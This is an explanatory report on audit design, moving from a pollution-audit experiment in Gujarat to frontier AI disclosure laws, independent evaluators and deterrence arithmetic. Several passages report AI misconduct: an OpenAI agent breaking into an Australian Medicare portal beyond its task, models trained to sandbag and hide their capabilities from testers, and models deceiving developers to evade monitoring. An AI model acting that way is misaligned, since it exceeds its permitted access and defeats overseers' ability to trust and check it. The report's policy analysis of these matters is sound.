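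The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the system's strict formal rules, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently leaving out measurements.

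Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
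- Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's measurements matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below it, perhaps because a very low figure would have looked suspicious. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report pollution below the limit.

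Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the auditors' incentives rather than from a change in who did the audits.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The experiment left these penalties unchanged but made it harder for an auditor to hide a violation. It is therefore good evidence for the role of d in the deterrence condition, and it measured what firms did as well as what they reported.

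The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped in the second year, but they did not assign that change separately. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a charge that every plant pays regardless of what its auditor reports.

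### How much would it take to keep an auditor honest?

A simple model of collusion shows why the four changes could reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor finds a misreport, and the firm offers the auditor a bribe to leave it out of the audit report. With probability q, a second auditor repeats the check and exposes the cover-up. The firm then loses F despite the bribe, and the first auditor loses L, which could include its licence and future fees.

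The bribe reduces the firm's expected loss from F to q × F, so the firm will pay up to (1 − q) × F. An auditor that cares only about money will refuse anything less than q × L. The two cannot agree on a bribe if

q × L ≥ (1 − q) × F.

With q = 0.2 and F = 50, the auditor has to have at least 200 to lose. If the firm also chooses its auditor, an honest report might cost the auditor future business worth R. The condition then becomes

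q × L ≥ (1 − q) × F + R.

If R = 10, the auditor needs to have 250 to lose. If R is larger than q × L, the auditor gains by staying silent, so the firm may not need to offer a bribe.

In Gujarat, random assignment and central payment removed most of R. The repeated measurements raised q from almost nothing to 0.2, and the accuracy bonus increased L. Duflo and colleagues argue that the effects of these changes depend on one another. Higher pay does little without repeated measurements, because a plant can still bribe the auditor. Repeated measurements do less if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients.

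The model is also another reason to doubt that larger fines always help. If F doubles from 50 to 100, a firm will pay twice as much to keep a misreport out of the audit report, and the auditor must have 400 to lose, instead of 200, to stay honest. An authority that raises fines for firms may therefore need to check its auditors more often. If q rises to one in three, an auditor with 200 to lose will stay honest even with the larger fine.

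Governments have rarely changed who pays auditors. Duflo and colleagues did not know of any enacted reform that fundamentally altered auditors' incentives. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the securities regulator had recommended such a rule.

### How much should an auditor tell the firm?

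Even an honest auditor can help a firm misreport by revealing too much. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models an auditor who can reject a company's accounts but cannot write them. The auditor knows the right value for an asset but accepts any figure close enough to it, because rejecting the accounts is costly. The manager wants to report the highest value the auditor will accept.

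In one of Matsuno's examples, the manager knows only that the right value lies between 1 and 9, and the auditor accepts any report within 1 of it. Suppose the right value is 5.4. If the auditor reveals this, the manager will report 6.4. If the auditor instead says that the value is between 5 and 7, the manager does best to report 6, which is sure to be accepted. Reporting 6.5 would gain half a point, but that isn't enough to justify a one-in-four chance of rejection.

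With the vague message, the report is wrong by 0.5 on average and is too low as often as it is too high, whereas the precise message always makes it too high by 1. If the auditor said nothing, the manager might report a value the auditor had to reject. Matsuno finds that the best messages are just precise enough to make the manager submit an acceptable report.

Auditors approve more than 99 per cent of US public companies' accounts. Matsuno suggests that one reason is that auditors tell managers roughly what they will accept, so managers have little reason to submit anything else. But auditors in Gujarat also approved many plants, and independent measurements showed that many of those approvals were false. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence about an auditor's honesty unless somebody repeats part of the audit.

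Ecuador's experience shows that the advice to be vague depends heavily on enforcement. Firms told the authority's exact figure corrected 93 cents of each missing dollar, while firms told only that there was a gap corrected 36 cents. A vague notice left firms free to guess low because those that corrected too little usually faced no consequences. In Matsuno's model, by contrast, a manager who reports too high a value risks rejection.

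Greater independence can also make an auditor less informative. In Matsuno's model, a more independent auditor finds it easier to reject accounts, so it accepts a narrower range of reports. Even so, it may give less information overall if the manager has a strong incentive to exaggerate. In the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, critics complained that auditors had stopped giving companies enough guidance on difficult questions. The Gujarat experiment could not test this effect, because measuring pollution leaves less room for interpretation than valuing an unusual asset.

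### Which predictions still lack a field test?

The evidence is strongest that firms shift misconduct to entries and days that auditors do not check, and that auditors report more truthfully when they no longer depend on the firm they audit. Randomised experiments support keeping inspection dates unpredictable and reforming auditors' incentives, though each took place in a single industry. The Ecuadorian study measures the shift in misconduct precisely, but in a country where the tax authority could rarely punish anyone.

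No study here tests the formulas for dividing audits between forms of misreport, and none tests a pass mark above the true requirement or an extra penalty for concealment. People in Song's laboratory experiments misreported less under random audits than the theory predicted, perhaps because they disliked risk, which gives some reason for caution about exact predictions.

The effect of very large fines is also untested. Chilean vendors all faced the same $200 fine, and the Finnish and American studies compared audited and unaudited taxpayers under the same penalties. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they could lose their licences, but hardly anybody was checking their work, and Becker's argument also predicts no deterrence when the chance of detection is close to zero.

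To test Becker's advice, an authority would have to raise the fine for some firms and audit them less often, keeping the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit constant. Researchers would need to follow the firms for several years because, in the inspection game, violations may fall at first and then return. They would also need a separate way to find misreports, like the shoppers in Chile or the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the larger fine had made firms more honest or only better at hiding misreports.

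## What must frontier AI developers report, who checks it, and what are the penalties?

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws on what developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models must disclose about safety. The US still had no comprehensive federal law that month (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Six US technology companies had instead signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

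| Regime | What developers must report | Who may audit | How often | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, and documents about the model when the European Commission asks | The Commission, or experts it appoints | No fixed interval | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission's powers: 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents | No audit required | – | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
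| California SB 813 | Nothing | Organisations that the state designates | When a developer chooses | None for developers | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing (it regulates auditors) | Registered auditors only | – | Auditor's removal from the register | 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, serious incidents | No audit required | – | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
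| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents, risks from internal use | An independent third party that the developer hires | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing to the public or the government | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

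Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York make developers publish safety plans and update them every year. But the law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their plans.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The state maximums are the same for companies of any size. DLA Piper (2026) points out that California, unlike New York and Illinois, does not raise its maximum for repeat violations.

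In all three states, the attorney general brings cases for civil penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits over violations. California's law has no such clause, and it lets certain employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting problems.

### What a developer has to disclose

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) illustrates these duties in practice. The details below come from the engrossed bill, an official text from before the governor signed the law in July 2026. Its audit dates and maximum penalties match those reported for the enacted law in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

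Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its model weights.

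The developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

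A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours for ordinary reports, while California allows 15 days.

A narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits these duties. The risk must be one of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

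The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. The theft of a model's weights is itself an incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hypothetical developer with eleven serious incidents in a year might not have to report any of them.

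The public will also see less than the state does. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, though from 2029 the agency will publish anonymised, aggregated information about those reports each year.

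### False, misleading and incomplete statements

Illinois prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. California's SB 53 has an identically worded prohibition.

These laws cover misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer may not be able to defend a claim by showing that it is literally true. Suppose the developer gives testers a specially tuned model and accurately reports that the tested model refused 97 per cent of dangerous requests. If customers use a different version, the statement could be materially misleading.

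Neither law mentions omissions in this prohibition. In Illinois, however, the attorney general can still pursue some omissions, because a large developer also faces a penalty for failing to report a critical safety incident or to publish "a compliant document". Leaving out an incident that falls outside the legal definition would be a violation only if the omission made another statement misleading or broke the developer's own framework.

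Both states make an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement has to meet both conditions, so sincerely believing a careless estimate is not enough. In Illinois, the exception applies only to the prohibition on false and misleading statements, not to failing to report an incident, skipping an audit or breaking the developer's own framework.

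The Illinois bill prohibits every frontier developer from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its main penalty clause applies only to large developers.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered omissions as well as false and misleading statements, but only if the developer made them knowingly. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law.

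The EU AI Act deals with incomplete answers more directly. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request, or refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. There is no separate good-faith exception, so an honest mistake can lead to a fine if the developer was negligent.

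### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor sees

Under the Illinois law, a large developer hires its own auditor every year. The auditor needs relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the results. The Gujarat experiment instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund.

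The engrossed bill does not require developers to change auditors after a certain number of years. It also does not provide for anyone to repeat part of an audit, and it sets no penalty for an auditor that overlooks a violation.

The auditor must get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

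The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest among its staff. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit must cover the framework, the transparency reports and the developer's statements about risk. It does not have to cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a separate section of the bill. An auditor would still learn something about how the developer handles incidents, because the framework has to describe this.

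Safety staff can also expose misreports. The bill bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

California does not require audits, but in September 2026 it enacted two laws about auditors. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law, so the term could include a voluntary audit of compliance with SB 53.

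Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable payment for the audit. Their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they received, so a reader could learn that a developer had withheld something if the developer shared the report. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the developer but does not require the auditor to publish it.

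Earlier versions of the bill would have prohibited an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still bars a registered auditor from having someone audit work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general. The state must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. Licensed accountants can meet several of the requirements by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

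California's other new law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The state will also write procedures for suspending organisations, and these must take into account whether an organisation has made material misrepresentations in its audit reports. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, the fact that the developer was audited is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

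### The White House accord and the bill in Congress

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, which President Trump called "self-policing".

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. They will also work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and a committee of independent board members will receive reports from both the internal team and the external evaluator.

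The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

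The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, could change the state rules. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unavailable at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws through executive action, including by creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. But none of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC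 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes.

### How much could an audit rule out?

None of these laws specifies how confident an auditor should be that a developer has not deceived it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear to anyone who reads an audit report:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
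|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
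| AAL-4 | Does all this thoroughly enough to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level is meant to withstand a developer trying to deceive its auditor. By this account, an auditor in early 2026 could not have ruled out serious deception, even if the developer cooperated. Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research to make the two highest levels possible.

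An auditor's access should grow with the level of assurance and the scope of the audit. It could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A company could protect secrets by showing some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises. AI tools might also summarise information too sensitive to share directly.

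Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only employees use. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of just confirming results the company selected. The criteria should be protected against gaming. Because AI systems change often, an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

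Their conditions for independence go further than the Illinois and California laws. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait before starting work.

The proposal also calls for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new non-profit body, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would set standards subject to government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that already evaluate AI models and might gain work from such a system.

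### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

The consulting firm Accenture was one of the first evaluators Anthropic announced. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

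In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. One of the update's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The terms differ considerably between evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

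| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

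SecureBio has a much smaller task, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

These terms followed a dispute about who would control the results. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

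Both companies choose their own evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence. Who should pay the evaluators is less settled. In October, Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, listed their funding, access and reporting lines as open questions.

The same article reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with safety assessors.

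On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which does not require that level of access.

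## What does the theory predict for audits of frontier AI developers?

The theory assumes that a firm knows the truth and picks the most profitable way to misstate it. Cases involving AI developers show how a company's reports can leave people with a false impression, but they rarely reveal what the company knew or intended.

### Late reports and favourable scores

A company can mislead by reporting something true too late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending for an internal test broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government described the impact as minor.

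Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November:

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
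| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him saying the company's response "was not good enough". Services Australia did not know about the breach for at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it, though nobody has shown that OpenAI delayed in order to mislead.

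On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, but this incident did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Services Australia's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without the agency's agreement. Delaying publication can protect a victim that is still fixing its systems, but it does not justify waiting to tell the victim.

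Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that rarely searches its logs would therefore have fewer deadlines to meet than one that searches them carefully. Under a similar rule, the first 54 days might not count, though the breach would probably fall outside Illinois's own definition of a critical safety incident.

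A developer can also choose which of several true figures to report. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, the organisation behind it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what the model remembers between steps.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which gives models from all companies the same minimal interface, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. It reports both because the first compares models on equal terms and the second shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. Across the two harnesses and six reasoning settings, ARC Prize published twelve true scores for the same model, ranging from 17.5 to 99.9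 per cent.

OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure near the start of its launch announcement. Many reports compared it with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without explaining that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, the new model scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

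In a safety audit, by contrast, a developer looks better if its model scores low on a test of dangerous capabilities, and it could get a low score by using a less helpful harness. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the harness itself or asking for the results from every harness the developer tried.

TNW also mentions cases that resemble falsification and omission. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model instead of the public one, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's documentation for Astra omitted the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up.

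OpenAI's launch figures also changed after publication. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent, then back to 4.2 per cent. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and some of the changes improved a competitor's scores. An auditor who sees only the final figures cannot tell whether a developer corrected an error or picked the best run, so the auditor needs a record of all the runs.

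Even a figure that an auditor can reproduce may depend on which test the developer chose. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. An auditor could rerun the test and confirm Astra's result without learning how Astra would do on a test someone else designed.

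### What could the statutory fines deter?

Suppose a misreport lets a developer launch a model early and gain $100 million. This gain is invented, but the fines below are the maximums in the laws described earlier, applied to a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. The table shows how large p × d, the overall chance of catching the misreport, would have to be:

| Maximum fine | If the developer keeps the gain | If it also forfeits the gain |
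|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | No chance is high enough | 0.99 |
| $3 million (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | No chance is high enough | 0.97 |
| $600 million (3% of turnover, EU) | 0.17 | 0.14 |

A $1 million fine alone cannot deter this misreport, because a developer certain to be caught would still come out $99 million ahead. If the developer must also forfeit its $100 million gain, the total loss F rises to $101 million, and deterrence requires p × d to be at least 100/101, or about 99%. The threshold is this high because a developer that is caught loses only $1 million more than it gained, while one that is not caught keeps the full $100 million.

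With forfeiture, the deterrence condition can be rearranged to show the largest gain that a fine deters:

g = fine × (p × d) / (1 − p × d).

| Chance of catching the misreport | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $67 million |
| 0.5 | $1 million | $3 million | $600 million |
| 0.9 | $9 million | $27 million | $5.4 billion |

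These are illustrations rather than predictions of what a court would do. Authorities may impose much less than the maximum, but California's maximum applies to each violation, so ten false statements might cost a developer $10 million. With forfeiture, p × d would then need to be 0.91. The EU fine applies to answers that a developer gives to the European Commission, so p includes the chance that the Commission asks.

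A developer could also lose customers and investors. If this cost it $500 million, a p × d of 0.2 would be enough to deter misreporting even with a fine of $1 million and no forfeiture. But customers and investors can react only if they learn about the misreport, so redacting the finding from a published audit report would remove most of the penalty.

A flat fine gives a developer little reason to end a delay. If it has missed a deadline and expects to pay the full $1 million, it loses nothing more by staying silent for another month. A fine that grew each day would give it a reason to report sooner.

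### What does an annual audit cover?

When a law requires an audit every year, p is close to 1 for the claims that the auditor must check. Deterrence then depends on d. In the example with forfeiture, d must be 0.99 with a fine of $1 million but only 0.14 with a fine of $600 million.

For claims outside the audit's scope, such as incident reports to the state in Illinois, p may stay close to zero. Suppose a developer could gain $100 million from a false claim about its safety framework or $40 million from hiding an incident. It faces a fine of $600 million and forfeiture in both cases, but the chance that anyone checks its incident logs is only 2 per cent:

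| | False claim about the framework | Hidden incident |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $100 million | $40 million |
| Audit probability | 1 | 0.02 |
| Detection rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total loss if caught | $700 million | $640 million |
| Expected profit | −$250 million | $33.6 million |

The developer will report honestly on its framework and hide the incident. To deter this, a regulator would have to check the incident logs with a probability of at least one in eight each year. Extending the audit to cover incidents would therefore do more to deter hiding them than raising a fine that is already large.

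An auditor may check only a sample of the items within the audit's scope. In the earlier example, an auditor who inspected 8 of 20 controls had an overall detection chance of 0.32. This is enough to deter a firm from misreporting to gain $100 million if its total loss if caught is $700 million, but not if the loss is $101 million.

Audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. This influence lets a developer affect both p and d before the audit begins.

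### How likely is an audit to find a misreport?

There is little evidence on detection rates for AI audits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute in which testers could not reliably identify models trained to hide their capabilities. The exercise involved only ten models and one team of testers, so it does not provide a usable detection rate for the deterrence condition.

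The Medicare case suggests that outsiders can miss incidents that leave evidence mainly in a developer's own logs. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. One case cannot show how often this happens, but OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and the share that had already noticed would give a rough estimate of how often outsiders detect them.

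Searching for such incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with the help of its AI models. Two days of this search cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois.

An outside auditor probably couldn't repeat the whole search, but it could test how well the developer's search works. For example, it could plant records of invented incidents in the logs and count how many the developer finds. Finding 30 out of 50 would suggest a detection rate of about 0.6 for similar incidents. The estimate would be less useful for incidents that somebody had tried to hide.

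Misreporting is easier to detect when an outsider controls the test. ARC Prize could publish both of Astra's scores because it ran the games itself and kept some of them private.

### Which audit rules catch which misreports?

An auditor can also catch more misreports by changing when it audits and what evidence it accepts. Burnat and Davidson compared five audit rules in their simulation of firms that file twelve reports. The last three columns show how many reports a firm files, on average, before the one that gets caught:

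| Audit rule | Number of audits | Firm exaggerates every time | Firm also uses a smaller sample | Firm exaggerates only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | 1 | 5.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third report | 4 | 2.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Random dates, announced in advance | 4 | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third report, with a minimum sample size | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never caught |
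| Every fourth report, then all reports after a suspicious gap | 2, rising to 8 | 4.0 | Never caught | Never caught |

No rule catches a firm that knows the audit dates and exaggerates only between audits. When the auditor kept its random audit dates secret, it caught a firm that exaggerated in every report in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 reports. It also caught a firm that guessed the dates and told the truth on the dates it guessed, after an average of 2.1 reports.

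Under the last rule in the table, the auditor is slow to catch the first exaggeration but then checks every later report. Four of the firm's exaggerated reports escape an audit, compared with eight if the auditor checks every third report, but the last rule takes twice as many audits.

A minimum sample size would stop a developer from using a test with very few questions to hide a poor result. It would also flag an honest developer that had few cases to report. The simulated firms follow fixed instructions and do not weigh gains against penalties. The results therefore show which misreports each rule can catch, but not which ones developers would choose.

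### Moving safety work to where auditors look

A developer can also respond to an audit by changing its safety work instead of its report. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study audits that use personal data, such as records of how a screening system treated different groups. To protect people's privacy, the audit service adds random noise to each statistic it releases. This protection limits the statistics' overall precision, so making one more precise makes the others less precise.

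The auditor announces how precise each statistic will be and how it will divide its follow-up investigations. The developer then decides how much to spend on reducing each harm. Because it cares about the harm the auditor is likely to notice, it works hardest to reduce the harms the auditor observes best.

In one of the paper's examples, there are three harms of size 1, and the auditor considers the first three times as important as each of the others. The table compares equal attention to all three with a policy that concentrates on the first:

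| Harm remaining | Equal attention | More attention to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| First harm | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each of the other two | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total, counting the first harm three times | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total, counting each harm once | 2.51 | 2.59 |

Concentrating on the first harm is better if the auditor has judged its importance correctly, but slightly worse if all three harms are equally important.

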